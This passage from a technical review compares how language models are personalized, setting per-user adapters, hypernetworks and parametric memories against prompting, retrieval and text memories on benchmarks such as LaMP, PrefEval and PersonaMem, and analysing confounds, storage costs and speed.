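*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, which introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU), reports that private adapters improved on prompting in all seven tasks tested. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data. They made separate versions for plain questions, questions with retrieved records and questions with a text profile, so the prompting methods also benefited from shared training. They then trained an adapter for each of the 100 people with the longest records in each task.

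The best score on every task came from an adapter combined with retrieved records, a profile or both. Adapters alone did worse than four retrieved records on five of the seven tasks. Citation accuracy, for example, was 0.659 without personalization, 0.683 with an adapter alone, 0.756 with a profile alone, and 0.797 with an adapter, a profile and one retrieved record. The test had 123 questions, so the gain from 0.756 to 0.797 is five more correct answers.

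Adapters had a clearer advantage when nothing in a person's history resembled the question. The researchers simulated this by keeping only each person's 100 least relevant records. Retrieving one of these records lowered citation accuracy to 0.626, worse than no personalization, while adapters trained on them still scored 0.683. On tweets, however, retrieval still scored higher, at 0.543 to 0.528.

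In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) asked whether a user needs private training. Their method splits 50 other users' adapters into pieces, one for each adapted layer, and assembles a new adapter from the pieces that best match the new user's history. On classification tasks, the assembled adapters reached 99.28 percent of OPPU's performance. This fits Sui and colleagues' finding that private adapters have much of their content in common. In the same experiments, a text profile with one retrieved record beat private adapters on five of six tasks, all except product ratings.

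Tan and colleagues' hypernetwork, Profile-to-PEFT, did slightly better than a prompt containing the user's whole history, with an average classification accuracy of 0.580 against 0.575. OPPU scored 0.568. For test users unlike anyone in the training data, the hypernetwork scored 0.581 on classification against the long prompt's 0.575, but its ROUGE-1 score on writing tasks was lower, at 0.326 against 0.334. The hypernetwork had trained on other users' examples of these tasks and the prompted model had not, so such small leads are hard to attribute to personalization.

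*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for learned parameters. Its system, TAP-PER, learns eight vectors for each user and places them before the prompt, much as Kirk and colleagues did with ten. It also keeps an embedding of every past record. For each question, a shared network weighs these embeddings by relevance and age, converts them into eight more vectors and adds these to the user's own. TAP-PER had the best or joint-best score on every measure in six LaMP tasks.

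TAP-PER uses records of the user's history each time it answers, so its success can't be credited entirely to storing preferences in weights. Cao and colleagues tested it without the learned user vectors and, separately, without the records. On movie tags, accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.657 without the vectors and to 0.733 without the records. On product ratings, the records mattered more. The average error rose from 0.170 to 0.241 without them and to 0.188 without the vectors.

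### Why the results differ

The table compares the five studies on the three tasks they share. Each cell gives the scores without personalization, with the best prompting method, and with private adapters alone. For ratings, lower scores are better.

| Study | Base model | Citation accuracy | Movie-tag accuracy | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salemi and Zamani | FlanT5-XXL | 0.502 / 0.672 / 0.506 | 0.359 / 0.430 / 0.360 | 0.308 / 0.264 / 0.301 |
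| OPPU | Llama-2-7B | 0.659 / 0.756 / 0.683 | 0.478 / 0.622 / 0.600 | 0.223 / 0.214 / 0.179 |
| *Personalized Pieces* | Llama-2-7B | 0.536 / 0.656 / 0.560 | 0.340 / 0.469 / 0.463 | 0.645 / 0.301 / 0.262 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.519 / 0.563 / 0.531 | 0.345 / 0.413 / 0.391 | 0.452 / 0.344 / 0.281 |
| TAP-PER | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.642 / 0.683 / 0.654 | 0.595 / 0.598 / 0.679 | 0.286 / 0.304 / 0.218 |

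The studies agree more than their abstracts suggest. Prompts beat private adapters on citations in all five studies and on movie tags in four, while adapters beat prompts on ratings in four. These comparisons use the best of several prompting methods, which slightly favors prompts.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The titles of a few of someone's papers show which subjects they work on, which is enough to pick the likelier citation. Four retrieved reviews reveal little about how generously someone awards stars, because each review gives only slight evidence of it, but training uses all of that person's hundreds of reviews.

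The headline claims conflict partly because they are about different methods. Salemi and Zamani's 1.07 percent is for adapters alone, whereas OPPU's best results include retrieved text. Combining adapters with retrieval doesn't always improve results. When Cao and colleagues reran OPPU on Llama-3.1-8B, adding retrieval lowered its movie-tag accuracy from 0.679 to 0.542.

The amount of data per person also differed. OPPU's test users had an average of 960 reviews each, about five times as many as Salemi and Zamani's, and its adapters cut the rating error by 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for Salemi and Zamani's. But quantity can't explain the results for movie tags. OPPU's users had only 56 records each, compared with 87 for Salemi and Zamani's, yet its adapters raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. Salemi and Zamani's adapters raised it by only 0.1 points, even though they had trained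 on the same task they were tested on.

A more likely reason is the base model's prior training. OPPU's base model had already learned from other people's data how to choose among the tags, so each adapter only had to learn how one person differed from the norm. FlanT5 had no such training on LaMP, so each adapter had to learn both the task and the person's preferences from that person's records. But the two studies also used different models and training settings, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

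ROUGE is a problematic measure for the writing tasks because it is based on word overlap with the author's text, and a good headline in the author's style may share few of the same words. The differences are also tiny. OPPU's adapters raised ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.186 to 0.191. Since headlines are about ten tokens long, that is roughly one more matching word in every twenty headlines.

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a written profile, using Reddit posts and responses to news articles. On the Reddit posts, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 2.21, compared with 1.98 for a shared adapter without user data and 1.77 for a profile in the prompt. Both methods that changed the weights scored higher than the prompt, but all three scores are poor, and GPT-4o's ratings may differ from those the users would give.

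### Updating a memory as the history grows

To avoid retraining an adapter whenever its owner's history grows, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROTTT*, built a parametric memory that takes in new text as it arrives. The memory is a small adapter that sits between the layers of a frozen model. Software divides the user's history into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, in order of time, and updates the memory once per chunk:

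φₖ = φₖ₋₁ − η ∇L(Cₖ; φₖ₋₁)

φₖ is the memory's parameters after chunk *k*, *Cₖ* is the text of that chunk, and *L* is the model's next-token prediction error on that text. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction, with step size η. Adding new text requires only another step from the current parameters.

Training a model to predict someone's next word doesn't necessarily teach it what that person likes. Park and colleagues therefore trained the starting point, φ₀, on many other users. For each user, they ran the updates on the user's history, then asked the model to write the user's profile without seeing that history. They used the errors in the profile to adjust φ₀, so that later updates would capture the kind of facts a profile contains. Without this training, the same updates made the model worse at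 predicting ratings than it was with no memory.

The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. That test's score (AUC) is the chance that the model ranks a persuasive reply above an unpersuasive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other tests used LaMP's product ratings and two question types from PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test of what a model has learned about a user.

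| Method | Persuasion (AUC) | Rating error | PersonaMem: recommendations | PersonaMem: new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.466 | 2.103 | 0.273 | 0.088 |
| Full history in prompt | 0.475 | 0.892 | 0.273 | 0.140 |
| Five retrieved records | 0.436 | 1.763 | 0.491 | 0.246 |
| Text profile | 0.411 | 2.981 | 0.309 | 0.123 |
| Private LoRA adapter | 0.524 | 1.804 | 0.236 | 0.088 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.570 | 1.216 | 0.255 | 0.088 |
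| Profile-to-PEFT, no user data | 0.571 | 1.236 | 0.255 | 0.088 |
| ProTTT | 0.624 | 0.767 | 0.327 | 0.298 |
| ProTTT, no user data | 0.518 | 1.346 | 0.218 | 0.246 |

ProTTT beat the full history and every other method that stores user information in parameters, but retrieval did much better than ProTTT on recommendations. The table probably understates what prompts can do, because the base model is weak. Its average rating error was 2.1 stars, which is larger than the biggest error possible from always answering "3" (2 stars). A model this weak may be unable to use a long prompt or a profile even when it contains the answer.

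The PersonaMem questions have four options each, so ProTTT's 0.298 on new situations is barely better than guessing. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, ProTTT again did much better than the full history on ratings. Its persuasion score of 0.599, however, was about the same as the 0.598 of the base model with no information about the user.

Park and colleagues also tested how well older information was retained. They joined the histories of several people with compatible traits to imitate one long history, added them one at a time, and measured the probability that the model gave to each person's written profile. Each profile became much more probable after its own history was added. As seven more histories followed, the first profile became less probable, but it fell less with the memory than when all the histories stayed in the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average log-probability per token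 fell by about 0.48 with the memory and 0.68 with the prompt, so a typical token of the profile kept about 62 percent of its earlier probability with the memory and 51 percent with the prompt.

Step-by-step updates therefore erode older information, as the theory suggests, though a crowded prompt can do worse. Persuasion scores similarly declined as the prompt grew from 30 to 100 items, but held steady with the memory for up to 300 items. The joined histories contained no contradictions, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Ruth started to eat fish. It also measured the probability of a description of the user, and a model can describe a preference without acting on it.

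### How much of a gain is personal

The results without user data matter more than the ranking. Profile-to-PEFT raised the persuasion score from 0.466 to 0.570, but it scored 0.571 with an empty profile and an empty history. In this experiment, the hypernetwork had learned how to judge persuasive replies in general, and information about the individual did not improve its score.

This does not refute the original work on Profile-to-PEFT. Park and colleagues retrained the hypernetwork for a model less than a tenth the size, and the persuasion test has only 74 questions from 12 people. But a control in the original paper raises the same doubt. When Tan and colleagues replaced the users' profiles with random ones, average classification accuracy fell only from 0.581 to 0.570, still above the unpersonalized model's 0.532. By that measure, about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on having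 the right profile. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy to 0.535, which would mean that nearly all of the gain depended on having the right one. The two controls can't both measure how much of the gain comes from personalization, and a shuffled profile may do harm that a random one does not.

ProTTT shows a clearer benefit from a user's history, which raised its persuasion score from 0.518 to 0.624 and cut its rating error from 1.346 to 0.767. On PersonaMem's new situations, however, three-quarters of ProTTT's lead over the base model was present without the history. Adding the history produced three more correct answers out of 57.

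Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Aplaud*, which used individual Americans' earlier survey answers to predict their answers to new questions. This task is closer to stated opinions than LaMP is. Their method adds a small correction for each person to a shared adapter. On three of five surveys, 7-billion-parameter models with these corrections were more accurate than GPT-5 with five of the person's earlier answers in its prompt. GPT-5 was more accurate on the other two. On one of those two, the General Social Survey, a shared adapter with no personal component did best, scoring 0.565, compared with 0.511 for GPT-5 and 0.461 for the best personal corrections on the same base model.

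To measure the effect of personalization alone, researchers need to run the same trained system with the user's data and then without it, or with another person's data, and count only the difference in results.

### Storage, training time and speed

Salemi and Zamani calculate that a rank-8 adapter for FlanT5-XXL takes 55 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million users would take 55 terabytes. For a platform with 100 million users, they assume larger adapters of 200 megabytes, or 20 petabytes in total. The text profiles in Park and colleagues' persuasion test averaged 268 tokens, or roughly a kilobyte each.

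Several newer methods store much less than OPPU. *Personalized Pieces* keeps only a list of borrowed pieces and their proportions, which takes 38 times less space. TAP-PER, by Cao and colleagues, stores about 32,000 learned numbers per user instead of OPPU's 4.2 million, but this count excludes the embeddings of past records that it also keeps. For someone with 1,000 records, these embeddings take about 8.2 megabytes, nearly as much as an OPPU adapter.

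Training times vary widely with the data and the hardware. For product ratings, OPPU needed about 20 minutes per user on a single graphics card in *Personalized Pieces*, but around 20 seconds in the tests of Profile-to-PEFT. Profile-to-PEFT produced an adapter in 0.57 seconds, but its hypernetwork first took about seven and a half hours to train. Tan and colleagues estimate that the method makes up this training time after 1,450 users.

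Once built, an adapter speeds up answers because the prompt stays short. In the persuasion test, ProTTT cut the average prompt from 18,900 tokens to 748 and the time per question from 274 milliseconds to 26. Building the memory took 2.8 seconds per user, so ProTTT saved time after about a dozen questions. A server could instead store a processed copy of the user's history to avoid rereading it, but at this length the copy would take up about two gigabytes. Weights lose their speed advantage when the text is short. With only a profile in the prompt, the model answered in 16 milliseconds, faster than ProTTT, whose memory adds some computation between the layers.

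## Benchmark comparisons using stated preferences and choices

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant follows a user's stated preferences, which LaMP can't show. To use the paper's example, if Ruth says she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, a good reply would leave out the jazz clubs, even though most visitors would want to hear about them. Other researchers have since used PrefEval to compare prompt text with generated adapters, so its results bear more directly than LaMP's on which approach follows preferences more faithfully.

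### A preference stated early and tested later

PrefEval contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question across 20 everyday topics, such as travel, shopping and entertainment. A generic answer to each question would probably violate the paired preference. Every preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 test pairs. The user states it in one sentence, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers, or mentions it in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else.

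The researchers separate the preference from the question with unrelated turns from real conversations with language models. A turn is one message and its reply. With 300 of these turns, the prompt is about 103,000 tokens long. The preference stays in the prompt, so the model always has the information it needs.

In the main task, the model writes a reply and Claude 3 Sonnet checks it for four types of error. In a preference-unaware violation, the reply recommends the jazz club as if Ruth had never mentioned her tastes. In a hallucination violation, it attributes some other preference to her and breaks the real one. In an inconsistency violation, it acknowledges that she dislikes jazz, then recommends the club anyway. An unhelpful response breaks no preference but gives her nothing useful, for example because the model says it doesn't know what she likes. Preference-following accuracy is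 the share of replies with none of these errors. The researchers checked 200 of Claude's verdicts by hand and found 5 percent of them wrong.

When users stated their preferences outright and the 2024 models received no further help, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 30 percent within five turns. After ten turns, or roughly 3,000 tokens, most models were below 10 percent. The researchers then added a sentence before the question reminding the model to consider the user's earlier stated preference. The table shows preference-following accuracy, in percent, on one of the 20 topics, restaurants for travellers.

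| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The reminder contains no information about the user, so Gemini's jump from 7 to 91 percent means that it could find the preference ten turns back but did not use it without being reminded. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, could still find the preference but needed the reminder to use it.

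The types of error changed along with the accuracy. Without reminders or other help, models mostly seemed to answer without taking the preference into account. With reminders and similar prompts, they more often contradicted a preference they had just acknowledged, or invented one. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Retrieving the five most relevant exchanges and repeating them in the prompt gave the best accuracy for most models.

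Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation. Even an earlier, contradictory preference improved its adherence to the one being tested. The researchers conjecture that repeatedly stating preferences makes the model pay more attention to all of them. If so, a single remark surrounded by unrelated chat is an unusually hard case, and a profile that lists a dozen preferences together may work better than PrefEval's scores suggest.

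PrefEval also has a multiple-choice task, in which only one of four options fits the preference. Models score much higher on this task than when they write their own replies. With about 3,000 tokens of conversation and no reminder, six models scored between 42 and 74 percent. Scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.73, so multiple choice is a reasonable way to rank methods, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model's own replies would respect a preference. The comparisons with adapters below all use multiple choice.

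### Moving the reminder into the weights

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, Mistral-7B, on 16 of the 20 topics. They first collected Mistral's own replies to questions that immediately followed the preference and included the reminder. They then trained the model to give the same replies when up to ten unrelated turns separated the preference from the question. On the four topics it had not seen, the fine-tuned model without a reminder or retrieval beat the original model with retrieval, which had been the best method. The training also improved its accuracy in conversations of 70 turns, and the model attended more to the part of the prompt containing the preference.

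This training was shared across users. The test preferences were new, so the model could only have learned them from the prompt. The procedure resembles context distillation, but it moved only the reminder into the weights and left the preference in the prompt. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning makes prompts work better, but it doesn't support storing a person's preferences in weights.

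### Later benchmarks and newer models

Scores are no longer near zero, but the pattern behind them partly persists. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) presents RealPref, which has 100 simulated users, each with a life story and ten preferences. Each user also has three preferences that a listener could infer from the others. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. The users express their preferences in four ways: directly, during a related conversation, through hints such as rhetorical questions, and through experiences recounted over several sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each open-ended reply from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. On 100 replies, its scores correlated at 0.88 with a human judge's.

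GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were clearly better at this than the other five models, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But both GPT-5 models' scores fell at every step as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and were lower for hints than for direct statements. Scores fell further at the same total length when Guo and colleagues moved irrelevant conversations to the end of the history, between the preference and the question. Inferred preferences were harder than stated ones, even with a reminder.

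With 142,000 tokens of history, the simple reminder still helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval or worked examples did. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped most. A smaller test compared retrieval of raw conversation turns with Mem0, a commercial memory product that extracts notes from conversations and retrieves those notes. When users stated preferences directly, the awareness scores were almost equal (4.45 for raw turns and 4.48 for Mem0). For preferences that emerged over several sessions, raw turns scored 3.70 and Mem0 scored 4.29, probably because Mem0 had already combined the clues when it extracted its notes.

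RealPref also exposed a weakness in multiple-choice tests. Without any conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right option out of four 56 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues suspect that the options reveal the answer when the preference is a dislike. If Ruth dislikes jazz, for example, the three wrong options all involve jazz and the right one doesn't. When the researchers showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, it got 55 percent right, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

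Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder. *HorizonBench* (2026) excludes questions that models can answer without the history. Of the 25 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent, and ten did worse than random guessing among five options. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on a user's activity across several platforms. It tested eight combinations of model and memory method, which scored between 47.7 and 53.7 percent overall. The methods were the full history, a self-updating text memory, Mem0 and a search agent, and none was best throughout. Models released since then may well score higher, and these figures are not comparable with PrefEval's.

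### From a conversation history to an adapter

*DPPM* (Dual-Path Parametric Memory; Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for weight updates. Its system splits the user's history into *T* chronological segments. The first half of Doc-to-LoRA, an existing hypernetwork, turns the text of each segment *t* into a list of numbers, *q*ₜ. DPPM combines *q*₁ to *q*_T into a single list, which the second half of Doc-to-LoRA turns into the matrices of one LoRA adapter for the whole history.

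An obvious way to combine them is to keep a running total. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, do this with the update

hₜ = zₜ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) qₜ

where *h*ₜ is the memory after segment *t*, and *z*ₜ, which a trained network computes separately for each number in the list, is the fraction of the old memory to keep. The trouble is that each update multiplies the older contributions by another fraction. If *z* were always 0.9, the first segment would retain 3.4 percent of its original weight after 32 more segments. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version. Take two histories that differ only in segment *i*. If every later update shrinks the difference between the two memories to at most a fraction κ of what it was, then at the end

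difference ≤ κ^(T−i) × initial difference

Ruth could mention once, in January, that she is vegetarian, and the memory might hardly reflect it by December.

DPPM's first path, called Evidence, avoids this by taking a weighted average of all the segments at once:

e = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_T q_T

The weights depend on what each segment contains and add up to 1. An early segment is not weighted less for being early, although its weight still shrinks as the history grows. But an average ignores order, so "I'm vegetarian" followed by "I eat fish now" gives the same result as the reverse, even though the two call for different dinner suggestions.

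The second path, Delta, handles changes. It keeps a table *S* and works through the segments in order. For each one it computes a key *k*ₜ, which determines where to look in the table, and reads out a prediction of what the segment will contain. It then writes back only the error:

prediction = Sₜ₋₁ᵀ kₜ

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ [βₜ (qₜ − prediction)]ᵀ

where βₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the error to write. A remark that repeats what the table already holds changes little, while one that contradicts it has a larger effect. DPPM mixes the outputs of the two paths in learned proportions and passes the result to the second half of Doc-to-LoRA. The model then answers with the adapter attached and no history in its prompt. All the original networks stay frozen. Training adjusts only the two paths and the mixture, about 527,000 parameters, to reduce errors on the benchmark's training questions.

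Chen and colleagues tested the argument about fading by placing a preference at different distances from the end of a history and measuring how much changing the preference altered the combined list of numbers. When 32 segments followed the preference, the DPPM memory trained on PrefEval kept 67 percent of its initial sensitivity, and the RPMem memory kept 12 percent.

The accuracy scores support the argument less clearly. On PrefEval, RPMem's accuracy rose from 79.6 percent after 10 turns to 84.0 percent after 300, and DPPM's lead over it shrank from 5.0 points to 3.7. If fading caused many of RPMem's mistakes, the lead should have grown. The model may still pick the right option when the preference has only a weak effect. DPPM's largest reported gain over RPMem was on a different kind of question, in which the model had to avoid attributing information about someone else to the user. RPMem's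 accuracy on these questions was 13.7 percent, and DPPM's was 50.2 percent.

### Unequal practice

The table gives some of Chen and colleagues' results, in percent. All use Qwen3-4B as the base model except Metis, a model with a built-in memory that it updates as it processes text. LightMem, like Mem0, is a text memory. PersonaMem-v2 is the second version of a multiple-choice test about simulated users, and has 1,000 of them. Most of the users' preferences are implicit in their conversations.

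| Method | Trained on the benchmark's questions | PrefEval | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | No | 37.72 | 28.54 |
| Full history in prompt | None reported | 45.31 | 32.96 |
| Ten retrieved records | None reported | 57.96 | 32.50 |
| LightMem | None reported | 71.60 | 30.66 |
| Mem0 | None reported | 75.49 | 30.46 |
| Doc-to-LoRA alone | No | 30.06 | 24.86 |
| Metis-27B | No | 43.21 | 34.68 |
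| RPMem | Yes | 82.47 | 45.73 |
| DPPM | Yes | 86.79 | 54.22 |
| Correct preference in prompt | None reported | 93.52 | 61.08 |

Whether a method trained on the benchmark's questions (second column) explains the scores at least as well as whether it used text or weights. Adapters beat prompts by 11 points on PrefEval and 21 on PersonaMem-v2, but the two weight-based methods that did very well had trained on the benchmark's questions. On PrefEval, the two weight-based methods that had not were far behind Mem0, and Doc-to-LoRA alone scored lower than using no history.

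DPPM's memory modules were trained on five passes through 7,380 PrefEval questions or 18,527 PersonaMem-v2 questions. The test sets used different topics and different users, so the modules couldn't have memorized the answers. But they had been trained to find the one remark in a long conversation that decides a multiple-choice question. As far as Chen and colleagues report, the model that received the text methods' notes had no such training.

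A fair comparison needs a model that was trained on the same questions and reads the history or notes as text. Neither *DPPM* nor *RPMem* includes one. The closest is a control in *RPMem*, a fine-tuned model that is given the user's full history, but it was trained on assistants' replies in other conversations, not on the benchmark's questions. It scored 40 percent on PrefEval after 70 turns, 5 points below the same model without fine-tuning.

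There are good reasons to expect training to help the text methods. Training greatly improved Mistral-7B on PrefEval's open-ended task. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on its own benchmark after reinforcement learning on the benchmark's task, and that adding a memory that the model maintains improved results further.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues partly addressed the imbalance by training RPMem's gate on a different benchmark, PERMA, before testing it on PersonaMem-v2. With Qwen3-8B, this version scored 36.3 percent, compared with 31.1 for the full history and 30.0 to 30.5 for retrieval, Mem0 and LightMem. With the gate trained on PersonaMem-v2 itself, RPMem scored 40.2, so it kept a little over half of its lead over the full history when trained on PERMA instead. This is the best evidence that an adapter can draw more from a long history than a prompt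 can, though PERMA also consists of multiple-choice questions about users, and the text methods were not trained on either benchmark.

Much of a PERMA score can come from something other than knowledge of the user. The questions have eight options, so guessing should give 12.5 percent, but Qwen3-8B scored 62 percent with no history. Across three variants of the test, the average score was 70 percent with a prompt containing the correct annotation of the user's preferences, 75 percent with the full history and 88 percent with RPMem. The annotations may leave out useful details, but RPMem scored so far above the others that it has probably also learned what right answers on PERMA tend to look like.

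Text memory sometimes scored higher even without the training. In Zhao, Cao and colleagues' own PrefEval results for Qwen3-8B, LightMem beat the trained RPMem by 11.5 points after 10 turns and 6.7 after 70, but RPMem led by 1.3 points after 300. With two searches per question at 300 turns, LightMem led by half a point but took about ten times as long as RPMem to answer.

### Finding the right sentence

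The last row of the table, which is the most informative, shows a reference condition in which the researchers put the benchmark's own annotation of the relevant preference in the prompt. With this annotation, Qwen3-4B scored 93.52 percent on PrefEval, 6.7 points above DPPM and 48 points above the same model with the full history.

The full history also contains the preference, so the model does badly with it because of the other text in the prompt. The reference condition, which gives the model only the relevant sentence, scores 55.8 points higher than giving it no history. The full history achieves 14 percent of that gain, Mem0 68 percent and DPPM 88 percent. Mem0 and the reference condition differ only in the text they give the same model. Mem0's 18-point shortfall must therefore come mostly from extracting and retrieving the wrong notes, or from wording them badly. It can't come from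 a general inability of prompts to convey preferences.

On this test, finding the right sentence matters more than where the system stores it. DPPM may do better than Mem0 because its trained modules select information better as they combine the segments. Better-trained extraction and retrieval might improve selection in a text memory too. A direct test would give the prompt and the hypernetwork the same single sentence and compare the answers, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

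The reference condition relies on an annotator who already knows which preference the question is about, so nobody could deploy it as a method. Inserting a profile into every prompt comes close to this condition for someone like Ruth, whose three preferences all fit in the profile without any selection. For someone with hundreds of notes, most of the difficulty is in selecting the relevant ones.

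On PersonaMem-v2, the correct annotation raised the score only to 61.08 percent, so the model got nearly four in ten questions wrong even with the relevant information in front of it. For some questions, the system should not use what it knows, because the user has asked it to forget something or because the information may be too private to bring up. The system therefore has to judge whether to use a preference as well as find it. Mem0 recovered only 6 percent of the possible gain and DPPM 79 percent, but only DPPM had been trained on such questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether its advantage comes from better memory or better judgement.

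### When no method trains on the questions

Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) avoided the imbalance in *Latent Personal Memory* by not training any method on benchmark questions. They used the first version of PersonaMem, which has 20 simulated users with histories of around 32,000 tokens. The weight-based methods learned from each history only by predicting its next token, much as ProTTT does when it updates its memory. They tested private LoRA adapters and their own method, which stores about 65,000 learned numbers per user. A shared network uses the question to select from these numbers and produce a soft prompt, so its vectors vary with the question.

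The table gives their results with Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Method | Overall | Recalling facts | Tracking changed preferences | Fitting recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in prompt | 53.3 | 46.6 | 73.4 | 41.8 |
| Eight retrieved records | 44.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 41.8 |
| LightMem | 41.8 | 44.5 | 35.3 | 54.5 |
| Private LoRA adapter | 44.3 | 33.6 | 61.2 | 30.9 |
| Latent Personal Memory | 48.2 | 35.6 | 66.9 | 45.5 |

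Without practice on the questions, no method that stored the history in learned parameters beat the full history overall. Private adapters did about as well as retrieval overall, but they were better at following how a preference had changed and much worse at recalling facts. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) similarly found that private LoRA adapters captured a user's style well but confidently made up answers about facts missing from the user's history.

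The last column is closest to what PrefEval measures, because the model must choose the recommendation that suits the user. A text memory scored highest in this column and private adapters scored lowest. The percentages are consistent with a total of 55 questions, so the difference between those two methods is 13 answers.

Putting the full history in the prompt lost its lead as the history grew. On a version of the benchmark with 128,000 tokens per user, this method's accuracy was 14.5 percent below that of Latent Personal Memory, whose cost and prompt length had barely changed. Together with the PrefEval results, this suggests that a full-history prompt is a reasonable method for short histories but a weak baseline for long ones. Beating it on a long history is therefore little evidence that weight updates work better than prompts in general.

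### Preferences given as choices

Ruth may never say what she wants. If she only occasionally picks the better of two replies, a system has to infer her preferences from those choices. Training a private adapter with DPO would require many of them, but the few-shot preference optimization method in *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses just a few.

They treat each user as a separate small learning problem and train one model to solve such problems quickly. A training example contains several of a user's past choices, *c*, a new question *x*, the reply the user preferred, *y₁*, and the one they rejected, *y₂*. In one of their illustrations, a user has chosen a museum trip with the children over a bar crawl. The model should then favour a family resort over Cancún's nightlife when the same user asks about a holiday in Mexico. The main training objective is

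loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

g = log [π(y₁|x,c) / π₀(y₁|x,c)] − log [π(y₂|x,c) / π₀(y₂|x,c)]

As in DPO, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the model before training. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss is lowest at a specific gap, *g* = 1/(2β), and rises beyond it, so training has a point at which to stop widening the gap.

Like the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, FSPO trains one model for all users, and a new user's choices go into the prompt. A few choices provide limited information. Ten choices between two replies have 1,024 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user. In an extended version, the model first uses the choices to write a description of the user, e.g., that the person is family-oriented, and then answers using both the description and the choices. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the true one, which the researchers know because they invented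 the users.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million artificial choices and tested the model on up to 1,500 simulated users. The model had to write reviews in a user's style, explain things at the user's level of education, and answer open-ended questions to suit a described person. On average, its replies won 87 percent of automatic comparisons against an unpersonalized model's. In a controlled study with real people answering for themselves, the figure was 70 percent.

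The lower figure is more useful. A judging model can check a reply against a simulated user's short, consistent description, but real users are harder for automatic judges to predict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given participants' questions and memories along with two replies. It correctly predicted the participant's preferred reply 58.1 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common choice would have been right 55.0 percent of the time. This difficulty casts doubt on every score in this section that comes from simulated users, including all of DPPM's.

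A system can also convert the choices to text and leave the answering model's weights unchanged. *SynthesizeMe* (Ryan et al., 2025) turns a user's choices into a written persona, much as *POPI* does. Ruth could read such a persona and object if it described her liking for short replies as impatience with detail. FSPO's 70 percent comes from a comparison with a model that had no information about the user. The comparison shows that including a few choices in the prompt of a suitably trained model helps, but not whether a private adapter trained on the same choices would have done better or worse.

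## Experiments on persistence, revision and adjustable strength

Suppose Ruth mentions in January that she is vegetarian. She may want the assistant to take this into account ten questions later, in a new conversation in February, and in December, after the company has switched to another model. The table shows what each approach needs in each case.

| The preference has to last | Text in the prompt | Private adapter |
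|---|---|---|
| Within one conversation | The text must stay in the prompt, and the model must keep acting on it | The server must keep the adapter attached, and its effect must survive the growing conversation |
| Between conversations | Software must save the note and insert it again | The server must store the adapter and load it for the right user |
| After a change of model | Software can send the same text to the new model | The developer must usually train or generate a new adapter |

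Nearly all the experiments concern a single conversation, and most test a persona, a character or manner that a developer assigns to the model. A persona, like a user profile, usually reaches the model as a few lines of text, but it affects every reply. The results are therefore more relevant to general preferences, such as Ruth's liking for short answers, than to her diet, which matters only when food comes up.

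### Instructions that fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message. One might have to reply in French while the other had to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question and scored the other copy's answer with a short program, such as a language detector. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations, using system messages that set languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember. Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, followed its instructions less as the conversation went on, and so did GPT-3.5. Llama also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

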